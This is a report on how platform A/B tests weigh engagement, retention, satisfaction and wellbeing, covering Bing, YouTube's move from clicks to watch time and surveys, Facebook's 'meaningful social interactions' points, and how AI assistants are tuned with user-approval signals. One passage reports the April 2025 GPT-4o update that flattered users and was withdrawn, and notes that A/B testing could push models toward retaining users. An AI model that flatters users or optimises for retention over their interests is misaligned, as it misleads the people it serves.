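# Engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing in platform A/B tests, and what they predict for AI assistants

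## What does an A/B test measure, and what can it miss?

An A/B test is an experiment in which a company randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product and compares how the two groups behave. Search engines, social networks and video sites use such tests to decide which changes to ship, and developers of AI assistants now use them to choose between candidate models. Most of the measures companies compare are behavioural, such as clicks, minutes watched and visits, which are easy to collect and show the effect of a change within days. How well these measures reflect what people get out of a product varies, and sometimes the two move in opposite directions.

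In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe a test on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who did not find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked relatively good next to the bad results. Bing's executives judged the company's long-term progress by its share of all searches and by revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success on the measures they used.

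Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices: takings go up for a while, and then the customers go elsewhere. To find a metric that would not reward a broken search engine, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session here begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The first factor, the number of users, is useless in a test because the experimenter decides how many users go into each group. The third, queries per session, is ambiguous, since more queries can mean that people are struggling and fewer can mean that they have given up. That leaves sessions per user, which Bing made a key part of the criterion it used to judge experiments, on the assumption that satisfied users come back more often. Revenue still counted, but only if it rose without hurting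 measures like sessions per user.

A hypothetical example shows how the first reading misleads. Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20. Bad results raise queries per session to 2.2 and the total to 22, a gain of 10%. If the user later drifts to a competitor and sessions fall to 8, the total is 17.6, a loss of 12%. The drift is an inference in the Bing case, but another measurement by Kohavi and colleagues supports it. Three months after an experiment in which a bug gave users a very bad experience, the affected group had still not fully returned to its earlier level.

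### Random assignment and its limits

The strength of an A/B test lies in the random split. If a company simply compared people who chose a new feature with people who did not, the two groups would differ in age, habits and enthusiasm, and any of these could explain a difference in behaviour. When software assigns users at random, and keeps each user on the same version from visit to visit, such differences tend to balance out. The experimenter averages a metric over each group and subtracts:

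treatment effect = average with version B − average with version A

A statistical test then shows whether the gap is larger than chance would readily produce. The margin of error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of users, so halving it takes four times as many people. Running the test for longer often helps too, because more users arrive. Sessions per user is an exception. Kohavi and colleagues found that it varied more between users as a test went on, which roughly cancelled the benefit of the extra users, so an experimenter who wanted more precision had to put more people into the test each day.

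The metrics that are easiest to move are often the least informative. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) notes that a team can easily get more clicks on its own feature by making it bigger, but few experiments significantly improve sessions per user. Often the feature only takes clicks from the rest of the page. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019), a review of field tests, cites a similar case at Google News. A new recommendation method raised the click rate on recommended articles by around 30% among relatively active users, but clicks on the site as a whole did not increase.

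The count itself can also be wrong. In another of the 2012 cases, Bing added code that slightly slowed the page after each click. Users appeared to click more because the delay gave more of the messages that log clicks time to arrive. Several browsers had been cancelling those messages as soon as the user left the page.

An average also doesn't show who gained and who lost. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) points out that an average change of 1% may come from a 10% change for a tenth of users. The paper grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Diet videos, for example, may be fine for most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder. The usual comparison also measures effects only on the people whose feed changed. If a new ranking leads publishers to write angrier headlines, both groups will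 see them, so the difference between the groups won't include that effect.

The effect measured in an A/B test can also change over time. Users may click on something because it is new, or avoid it because it is unfamiliar, and both reactions wear off. Experimenters worry about this, perhaps too much when testing ordinary product changes. Kohavi and colleagues looked for an experiment in which, as users adjusted, a statistically significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction, and found none. Effects more often grew in their original direction. That is good evidence about tests lasting weeks, but Facebook later recorded a reversal that appeared only in a two-year comparison.

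A rise in a commercial metric is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong. Kohavi and colleagues (2014) describe a Bing test on 3.8 million users whose computers had third-party software that altered Bing's pages, typically by adding advertisements. Bing blocked the alterations for the treatment group. Those users came back more often, found results more often and more quickly, and brought in several million dollars more a year. Kohavi's textbook, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for advertisement titles that raised Bing's revenue by 12% without significantly hurting the key measures of user experience. The increase was so large that it set off an alarm meant to catch bugs. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) adjusted the ranking on a social media platform using a model of how users perceive content. Engagement, retention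 and content quality all improved in a 14-day test.

### Engagement, retention, satisfaction and wellbeing

This report distinguishes four kinds of outcome. Engagement is what users do with an item or a reply, such as clicking, watching, liking or writing another message. Retention is whether users come back, which companies measure by counting sessions or the number of people active on a given day. Satisfaction is how users judge an item or the whole product when asked. Wellbeing is how users' lives are going, including their mood, relationships and control over their time, whether or not they connect these to the product.

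Suppose a user opens a video app every evening and watches for 40 minutes. After a ranking change, the app shows her more of the true-crime series she likes, and she watches for 70 minutes, so engagement is up 75%. She still opens the app every evening, so retention hasn't changed. In surveys, she now rates the videos four stars instead of three. She also sleeps half an hour less, is short with her children in the morning, and blames her job. An analyst measuring only engagement would report a large success, one measuring only retention would report no effect, one measuring only satisfaction would report a modest success, and one measuring only wellbeing would report a harm.

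Companies have relied on the first two measures mainly because server logs already record them. Netflix's early recommender used star ratings, but Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that getting people to rate everything they read or watched was difficult, so designers turned to signals such as clicks and purchases. A click then becomes a proxy metric, an easily measured quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure.

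Asking people directly has limits too, because their answers barely differ between versions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most ranking changes shift satisfaction with a platform too little for a test to detect reliably. Effects on broad outcomes such as wellbeing are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, or less than a twentieth of the usual spread between people. The workshop paper warns against reading this as proof that platforms have no effect on wellbeing. In practice, though, a team choosing between two versions can detect a difference in clicks within a month but usually can't detect one in wellbeing.

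### Four ways to "maximise" a metric

Critics often say that a platform maximises engagement, and companies often deny it. Both can be right, because a metric can serve as a target at several levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four:

| Level | What it decides | Period | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking function | The order of items in one person's feed | Each time the system ranks a feed | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |
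| Launch test | Whether a change ships | Usually 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, items seen, quality |
| Holdout | Whether a team has met its goal | Typically 6–12 months | Change in items seen, daily active users, quality |
| Company goal | What a team or the whole company aims for | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue, views of rule-breaking content |

A holdout is a group of users the company keeps on an older or different version for months or years, so that slow effects have time to appear.

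A company might order its feed by predicted clicks, ship a change only if sessions rise, and pay its managers according to revenue. Whether it "maximises clicks" depends on which of these levels is meant. Problems can arise when a company takes a target from one level and uses it at another without checking that it still works. At Bing, share of searches was a reasonable company goal, because a better search engine should attract more searches over years. But it would have favoured the bug if used as the criterion for a test lasting weeks.

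Using engagement at the lowest level can also serve a higher-level goal. Several platforms told the workshop that users kept on roughly chronological feeds spent less time on the product and returned less often, and that the difference lasted for months or years. The ordinary feeds also used many other signals, including quality scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using engagement.

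### Inside a ranking function

A recommender system picks, from a large set of items, those with the highest value for a given user under some formula. In the general definition that Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, give, the formula can be anything: a predicted star rating, the provider's profit, a mixture. On large platforms its core is usually a weighted sum of predicted actions:

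score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is a model's estimate of the probability that this user will take a particular action on this item, such as liking or replying to it. Each w is a weight that the company sets, positive for actions it wants and negative for the others.

Suppose a feed has room for one of two posts, and the formula covers three actions. A like has a weight of 1, a tap on "not interested" has a weight of −5, and the company is deciding whether to give a reply a weight of 10 or 2. These numbers are invented.

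| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of "not interested" | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel about local politics | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Guide to mending a bicycle | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The quarrel's first score is 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.06 − 5 × 0.03 = 0.50. The quarrel ranks well above the bicycle guide with the heavy reply weight, but below it with the light one. The order flips at a reply weight of 5, although the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

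Real formulas are longer. X, formerly Twitter, added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of that code, says the system predicts about sixty actions for each post. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying the link 40 times as much as a like. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so one copied link is not worth 40 likes to the person who posted. Rare actions need large weights to affect the total. The weights also change often. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reported that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December.

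Nobody has a settled method for choosing these weights. Finding the set that best sustains retention would take many large, long experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues report that in practice a company can test only a small part of the possibilities. Past data give more precise estimates but mix the effect of an action with the kind of person who takes it. Workshop participants agreed that actions that take effort or show intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, seem to be worth more for retention than passive ones. YouTube's 2012 switch from clicks to a mix of clicks and watch time fits that pattern. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) instead treats each action as evidence about a hidden quantity, the item's value to the user. Such a model can learn that a retweet is stronger evidence than a click, and also what a combination of actions implies, which a plain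 weighted sum cannot express.

### How developers tune an assistant

An AI assistant writes replies rather than ranking existing items, but its developers also combine several scores and then test the result on users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. Developers take a model pretrained on a large body of text and train it further on ideal replies written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's replies to a prompt and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. After offline evaluations, hands-on trials by staff and safety checks, OpenAI gives the candidate to a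 small share of users in an A/B test. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns, which can include how often people return. User approval can therefore enter twice, as a reward signal during training and as a reason to launch, and it did so in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users. A reward signal acts on every reply it scores in training, whereas a launch decision yields only about one bit of information, ship or do not ship, as the forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* points out.

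## Why did YouTube move from clicks to watch time and then to surveys?

YouTube's recommendations at first favoured videos that people were likely to click on. In 2012 the company began favouring videos that kept people watching, and by January 2017 it was also asking viewers which videos they had liked and using the answers in its ranking. Staff made each change after finding a fault in the existing measure. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from YouTube, and much of it from Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering who joined in 2011 and took over search and recommendations.

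### Clicks and misleading thumbnails

In its early years, YouTube promoted the same popular videos to everyone, which didn't help someone who mostly watched cooking videos. It started building a recommendation system in 2008, according to Goodrow's 2021 post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*. The system's designers wanted more views, and a view began with a click. But people decide whether to click based on the title and thumbnail, before they have seen any of the video. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a 2012 post for video makers, YouTube admitted that it had been rewarding videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping people watching, and gave cleavage thumbnails as an example.

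Goodrow's example is a tennis fan in 2011 who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on a video that seems to show them and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommendation is another fan talking. If she opens three of these before she reaches the footage, a system that counts clicks records four successes, although only the last video showed what she wanted. Bing's broken search results similarly raised the number of queries.

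Clicks also depend on where a video appears. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube chooses the suggestions beside a playing video. Click rates fell steadily from the top of the list to the bottom, partly because the better suggestions come first and partly because people click on whatever is at the top. A model trained on these clicks will tend to favour videos that the existing system already ranks highly. To correct for this, the engineers gave each video's position to a small separate part of the model during training, so that this part would learn the effect of position, and left position out when ranking. Engagement rose by 0.24% in a live test. The correction doesn't address misleading thumbnails, though, because they attract clicks wherever the video appears.

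### The argument for watch time

In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". *Stretch*, Wojcicki and Goodrow's chapter in John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters*, describes the resistance he met. YouTube belongs to Google, which designed its search engine to send people to other sites as quickly as possible, so a plan to keep them watching struck many colleagues as heresy. The plan would also reduce views, which video makers cared about. Revenue would fall too, at least at first, because YouTube showed advertisements only before a video began, and people would start fewer videos.

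Goodrow needed six months to win the argument. YouTube launched the new ranking on 15 March 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20%. Watch time rose immediately, according to the 2012 post, which gives no figure. The new ranking also took into account what people watched after each video, so a three-minute clip that led to another 20 minutes of watching could rank above a 15-minute one after which the viewer left. YouTube told video makers that shortening their videos to raise the share that people finished wouldn't help, and that padding them wouldn't necessarily help either.

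Cunningham and colleagues say that after the switch, clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. The evidence for the rise in retention is thin, because they cite Goodrow's 2021 post, which reports the fall in views but gives no figure for how often people came back.

Goodrow defended watch time with a hypothetical YouTube search for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it clearly in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not teach the viewer to tie one. Colleagues from Google Search wanted to rank the one-minute video first, but Goodrow wanted the ten-minute one because YouTube's job was to keep people engaged. He writes that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of the long video, or even two, than all of the short one.

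The words "by definition" are a problem, because if more minutes always mean more happiness, no A/B test can ever find a change that raises watch time and makes viewers less happy. Watch time is still a reasonable rough guide, since people do abandon videos that bore or deceive them. A tennis fan who watches 20 minutes of highlights and a few seconds of commentary has shown YouTube a good deal about what they like. Watch time is a worse guide for the person with the bow tie, who has an event to get to and would be best served by leaving after a minute.

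In the 2021 post, Goodrow wrote that "not all watchtime is equal" and recalled staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. Under the rule he proposed in 2011, that viewing would have counted as a success.

YouTube expected to lose revenue at first by switching to watch time, so the change wasn't simply a way to make more money quickly. In the longer run, though, more watch time served the company's interest. More viewing gave YouTube more advertising to sell, advertising drew in more video makers, and their videos drew more viewers. YouTube therefore had a reason to keep treating watch time as a measure of viewers' happiness even when it was a poor one.

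### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 YouTube's leaders set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Goodrow says this was a tenfold increase, and that the managers who announced it pointed out it was still less than a fifth of the time the world spent watching television. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, calls the goal "a religion at YouTube". Goodrow told his boss he would resign if YouTube missed the deadline.

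From then on YouTube did nothing without measuring the effect on watch time. In 2016 the engineers looked for changes that would add as little as 0.2%, and found around 150. If each had added exactly 0.2% and the gains had compounded, the total would have been

1.002¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.35

or 35% more viewing in a year, from changes that few viewers would have noticed singly. YouTube reached a billion hours that autumn. Goodrow (2017), in *You know what's cool?*, presented the figure as a measure of how much people enjoyed the videos.

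By this point, watch time influenced how YouTube ranked videos and which changes it shipped, and it was also the company's main goal. If watch time had stopped reflecting how much viewers got from watching, the figures that managers checked every week would not have shown it.

But total daily watch time can also grow harmlessly, if more people watch rather than each person watching for longer. Wojcicki writes that YouTube's research found more room for growth in attracting new users than in getting teenage boys to watch twice as much. Daily views also rose sharply over the four years, despite the fall in 2012. These facts don't separate the effect of the ranking from the general growth of online video, but they suggest that YouTube didn't reach its goal only by getting the same people to watch for longer.

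### Demoting tabloid videos

YouTube made some changes during these years that it expected to reduce watch time. In 2015 staff noticed sensational videos on people's homepages and demoted them. One was titled "World's Worst Parents" and had a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. Goodrow says in the Doerr chapter that watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks, but had recovered and increased after three months. He explains that people looked for more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find.

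In the 2021 post, YouTube instead reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after it demoted "salacious or tabloid-type content", compared with having no limits. Goodrow leaves out the early loss, and the Doerr chapter has no figure for the later gain. The accounts are compatible if viewing went from 0.5% below the comparison at three weeks to 0.5% above it about eight weeks later. Someone may also have retold a single figure with the wrong sign. YouTube has given no margin of error for either number.

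Cunningham and colleagues describe the recovery as relative to a holdout, but the chapter they cite refers only to "this group". If YouTube instead compared viewing before and after the change, the season alone could have produced a difference of half a percent, since Goodrow says elsewhere in the chapter that people watch less in warm weather.

On either account, a launch test lasting a week or two would have ended before the recovery. A team judging the demotion by watch time alone would probably have rejected it, even though it later increased watch time. The case is also evidence that engagement and benefit to viewers can rise together in the long run. YouTube kept the change through the bad early weeks because its managers thought removing clickbait was right in itself.

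### Valued watchtime

The idea of measuring satisfaction came partly from Jim McFadden, an engineer who worked on recommendations. He had watched a recorded graduation speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and thought it was very good, but YouTube's data didn't record how much he had liked it. He also worried that many people regarded their evenings of sports highlights, comedy clips and make-up tutorials as a waste of time. In November 2017, when Arab News carried his account in a Reuters report, YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users. In one version, users rated a video from the past week as "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst".

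The 2021 post describes a version of the survey in which viewers rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube uses the ratings to calculate what it calls valued watchtime, which includes the time a viewer spent watching a video only if they gave it four or five stars. YouTube also asks viewers why they gave a high or low rating, for example whether they found the video inspirational or meaningful.

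Suppose someone watches three videos in an evening and rates them all. The numbers are invented.

| Video | Minutes watched | Stars | Valued watchtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation of accidents | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooking tutorial | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Football highlights | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 80 | | 20 |

YouTube records 80 minutes of watch time but 20 minutes of valued watchtime, because the 60 minutes spent on the compilation count only toward watch time.

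Among videos that people like, the measure still favours longer ones. A one-minute bow-tie lesson with five stars adds one minute, and an hour-long comedy with four stars adds 60. The measure also misses some differences in quality, because going from one star to three, or from four to five, doesn't change how much a video adds.

Most people never answer a survey about most videos, so YouTube trained a model on the answers it has to predict what everyone else would have said. Staff check the model by comparing its predictions with answers kept out of the training data. YouTube has not published a formula for using these predictions, but a simple one would multiply the expected viewing time by the chance of a high rating. A video with an expected viewing time of 20 minutes and a 30% chance of four or five stars would then count as 6 valued minutes, and one with an expected viewing time of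 10 minutes and an 80% chance would count as 8.

The held-back answers test how well the model predicts survey responses, but only for people who chose to answer. They don't test whether those responses are a good guide to how the viewing affected people. A question about the past week leaves more time for regret than a click or a like does, but it will miss effects that take months to appear or that the viewer doesn't connect with YouTube.

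### When did the surveys enter the ranking?

Company accounts disagree about when YouTube began using measures of satisfaction. Wojcicki and Goodrow say "as early as 2015", and they count likes and dislikes as well as surveys. In *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, Bergen and Shaw (2019) report that a spokeswoman gave 2016 as the year YouTube changed its recommendations to focus on satisfaction. According to the Reuters story, the feature based on survey answers arrived in January 2017.

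These may be stages of one gradual change. Counting likes needs no survey, whereas the January 2017 feature predicted which videos people would rank among the best they had recently watched. YouTube therefore started using the surveys at some point between 2015 and January 2017, and January 2017 is the safer date for their full use in recommendations.

Surveys did not replace watch time. YouTube pursued its billion-hour goal until autumn 2016, so any use it made of satisfaction measures before then came while it was still trying to increase watch time. The Reuters story described viewing time as YouTube's chief goal as late as November 2017.

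### Combining satisfaction with engagement

A 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues describes how YouTube combines engagement and satisfaction when it recommends what to watch next. YouTube first narrows its catalogue to a few hundred candidates. For each one, a model predicts engagement, such as whether the viewer will click and how long she will watch, and satisfaction, such as whether she will like the video, dismiss it, or give it a high rating. YouTube combines these predictions into one score by weighted multiplication, and its engineers set the weights by hand to get the best results they can on both engagement and satisfaction.

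The engineers do not print the formula, but weighted multiplication usually means raising each prediction to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. With just two predictions it would be

score = timeᵃ × ratingᵇ

where a and b are the weights. Take one video with an expected viewing time of 10 minutes and an expected rating of 2 stars, and another with 6 minutes and 4.5 stars, and set a to 1. If b is 0, the rating has no effect and the first video wins by 10 to 6. If b is 1, the second wins by 27 to 20. The order changes when b is about 0.63. So although YouTube included satisfaction in its ranking, outsiders who don't know the weights can't tell how often it changed what people saw.

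Better predictions can improve both watch time and satisfaction. The engineers tested a new design in which the predictions share some parts of the model but not others, so that learning to predict clicks interferes less with learning to predict ratings. Compared with a smaller model of the old design, the largest new model raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and satisfaction, as measured by surveys, by 3.07%. A model of the old design that used as much computation as the largest new one raised them by only 0.1% and 1.89%. With more accurate predictions, the system can find more videos that viewers will both watch and like. The weights matter when one video would be watched longer but another would be rated higher.

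YouTube later used an automated search to tune its ranking formula, and by 2024 it had replaced that formula with one that a model learns. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system whose main reward is "user satisfaction on watches", added up over a viewer's later visits as well as the current one. It ranks each video by

score = chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving the list) × lift

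The lift is the future satisfaction the system predicts if the viewer clicks, minus what it predicts if she leaves the list without clicking. The system subtracts the second figure because a viewer who ignores the suggestions may still find something good through the homepage or a search. In another invented example, the system predicts 5 units of satisfaction if she leaves, and is choosing between two videos.

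| Video | Chance of a click | Chance of leaving | Satisfaction after a click | Score with lift | Score without subtracting the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.10 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Celebrity clip | 0.30 | 0.10 | 5.5 | 0.38 | 4.13 |

With the subtraction, the documentary ranks above the celebrity clip because it adds more to what the viewer would have had anyway. Otherwise the clip ranks higher, since she is more likely to click on it.

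Wu and colleagues removed the subtraction in a live test. The satisfaction credited to suggestions beside the video rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. A team that measured only its own part of the site would have shipped the version that lowered satisfaction overall.

The new system beat the automatically tuned formula by 0.21% on its main measure, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. The measure is supposed to capture long-term satisfaction, but the tests lasted about a week, and the system learns from the past few days of viewing. The tests are good evidence that the system accounts for effects beyond the next click, but they can't show whether people are more satisfied with YouTube after a year.

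### Videos that people like and that are false

Surveys measure whether people liked a video, and people sometimes like videos that are false. Goodrow told Reuters that YouTube would love it if the satisfaction measure pushed down videos claiming that nobody had landed on the moon, "but people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". If a viewer named such a video one of the best she had watched that week, YouTube would recommend it and similar videos more widely.

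YouTube's surveys found that only a very small share of viewers were satisfied by what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so. Ranking videos by survey responses can still promote this content, because the ranking is personalized. If 2% of viewers would give a flat-earth video five stars and everyone else would give it one, its average would be only 1.08, but a good model would identify those 2% and recommend the video to them.

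Bergen and Shaw describe other ways feedback can mislead. Loyal fans tend to click "like" and give very positive survey answers whatever their favourite star uploads. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed to a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Dislikes can also mislead, as when large numbers of viewers disliked YouTube's review of 2018 to protest against the company's policies.

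YouTube responded by adding judgements from people other than the viewer. Evaluators follow public guidelines to assess, among other things, whether a video delivers what it promises, what expertise it needs, and the reputation of the speaker and channel. Doctors and other experts help with health videos. A separate assessment covers whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. YouTube trains models to imitate these judgements and applies the models to every video. It promotes news and information that scores well for authority and demotes anything it classes as borderline. In the 2021 post, YouTube says its responsibility to users and society can take priority over clicks, watch time, likes and survey answers.

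This had precedents at YouTube, which had kept racy and violent videos out of recommendations since 2011 and had demoted the tabloid videos before the surveys were in full use. In 2019 it extended the practice to borderline content, and Americans' viewing of such content through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. The demotion reduced exposure, but the 70% figure doesn't measure whether those viewers were happier or better informed.

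Goodrow also argues that borderline videos are not especially engaging, and notes that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos that say the Earth is round. But YouTube was already demoting borderline videos when he wrote this, which partly explains the low view counts. The tabloid case is better evidence because YouTube compared viewing with and without limits.

The human ratings mostly protect against falsehood and harm to others, and do little for viewers who stay up too late watching videos. A well-made documentary can pass every accuracy check and earn five stars even if the viewer has already watched three others since midnight.

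### What YouTube says now

By 2019 YouTube had added two more internal measures, according to Bergen and Shaw's sources. One counted all the time people spent on the site, including time reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify viewing that did more than keep people on their phones, but the company had not decided how to calculate it. YouTube declined to discuss either measure.

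The billion-hour goal came up again in February 2026, when Goodrow testified at a Los Angeles trial over whether social media are addictive. After the plaintiff's lawyer showed him company documents that made viewer engagement a priority, Goodrow said that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time" and that its purpose was to give people the most value (Dawn, 2026). His answer fits YouTube's current description of its ranking better than it fits the period from 2012 to 2016, when he had a personal deadline for increasing viewing time.

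Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, gave the company's latest account in a September 2026 interview on one of its own channels. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that he said YouTube aims for long-term user value, which it judges by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered. He said that no single metric was a good indicator of value. Someone might keep watching a video because they are waiting for a payoff that never comes. The weights on signals vary between people, and for the same person over time. Viewing time may matter more on a television, while likes may be more informative on a phone, where they are easier to give.

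Beaupré presented no data to support this, and his interviewer also worked for YouTube. The company has never published the weights it gives to watch time and predicted satisfaction, or survey results for individual videos. It also hasn't released a long-term comparison showing whether people end up more satisfied, or better off, when it uses surveys to choose their recommendations than when it optimizes only for watch time.

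## What happened when Facebook ranked for "meaningful social interactions"?

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open the site, to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. It gave users' wellbeing as the reason and expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to Congress and that journalists reported on in 2021.

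### The research on passive use

A few weeks earlier, in December 2017, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke had argued in a company post, *Hard Questions*, that social media can make people feel better or worse depending on how they use it. An experiment at the University of Michigan randomly assigned students either to read Facebook for ten minutes or to post or talk to friends there. The readers were in a worse mood at the end of the day. A study from UC San Diego and Yale found worse mental health among people who clicked on about four times as many links as average, or liked twice as many posts. In Facebook's study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in social support, depression and loneliness. The improvements were larger when they were talking with close friends.

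Of these three studies, only the Michigan one was an experiment. In the other two, people's moods may have influenced how they used Facebook. The Carnegie Mellon study also found benefits from one-to-one exchanges but not from broadcasting status updates. None of the three suggested that arguing with strangers about a news story would make people feel better.

Facebook also had a commercial reason to want more conversation. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, September 2021) that comments, likes and reshares (posts that users pass on to their own friends) fell through 2017. People had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. A data scientist later wrote that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that video and other professional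 content was part of the cause.

The research and the business worry were therefore both reasons for less video and more conversation. Facebook's concern for wellbeing may well have been sincere, but a rise in comments would look like progress on both problems even if it solved only the commercial one.

### Fifty million hours a day

On 31 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that changes to the site had cut the time people spent there by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. The figure describes the last quarter of 2017, and Facebook had announced the new ranking less than three weeks before he spoke. *We're Spending Less Time On Facebook, And Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great*, an NPR story carried by Public Radio Tulsa, attributes the fall to earlier changes, including changes to video recommendations that showed people fewer viral videos. Huddleston (2018),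 in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, mistakenly attributed it to the new ranking.

If 50 million hours was 5% of the total, people had been spending

50 million ÷ 0.05 = 1 billion hours a day

on Facebook, the same total that YouTube reached in 2016. Across 1.4 billion daily users, that is about 43 minutes each, of which they gave up about two.

The number of daily users rose slightly worldwide but fell in the United States and Canada for the first time, from 185 million to 184 million. Revenue for the quarter was 47% higher than a year earlier. Zuckerberg wrote that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than passively watching or reading, because people will put up with ads to see something they care about. So the drop in hours didn't necessarily cost Facebook money. It also doesn't show whether the people who watched fewer viral videos felt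 any better.

### The point system

With the January change, Zuckerberg gave product managers a new goal. They had been helping people find relevant content, and now they were to help people interact more with friends and family. To measure success, Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points, which Hagey and Horwitz found in the internal documents:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
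| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Staff called the total MSI, for "meaningful social interactions", and organised the feed to maximise it.

Suppose Facebook is choosing whether to show a user a friend's photo of her new puppy or a public page's post calling teachers lazy. This example uses invented probabilities and leaves out the multipliers at first.

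| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reaction | Chance of a reshare without text | Chance of a significant comment | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy photograph | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| "Teachers are lazy" | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.94 |

The second score is 1 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.05 = 1.94. The formula gives furious and kind comments the same weight. The user is about twice as likely to respond to the puppy, but the attack on teachers ranks higher because comments alone add 1.50 points to its score.

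Doubling the points for interactions between friends would raise the puppy post's score to 2.20 and rank it first. Hagey and Horwitz don't give the real multipliers. Even a large multiplier might not put the puppy post first if another friend had reshared the attack on teachers, because the argument in the comments could then also count as an interaction between friends.

Facebook also used a prediction called "downstream MSI", which estimated how likely people were to comment on or share a post as it was reshared. Unlike the other terms in the formula, which predicted what the user seeing the post would do, downstream MSI predicted what other people would do. A post could therefore appear in a user's feed largely because it was likely to start arguments among strangers.

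In this way, a goal about wellbeing became another count of engagement. Facebook consulted panels of users about which interactions were meaningful, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020). But the points rewarded effort, which platform staff also associate with retention, so a company that cared only about bringing people back might have chosen similar weights. Likes earned a point even though the research had linked heavy liking to worse mental health. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal plan to stop bullying and "engagement bait" from contributing to the metric, which means an insult could count as a meaningful social interaction until Facebook made that correction.

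### What users reported

The change worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as the company had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by data scientists that summer, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

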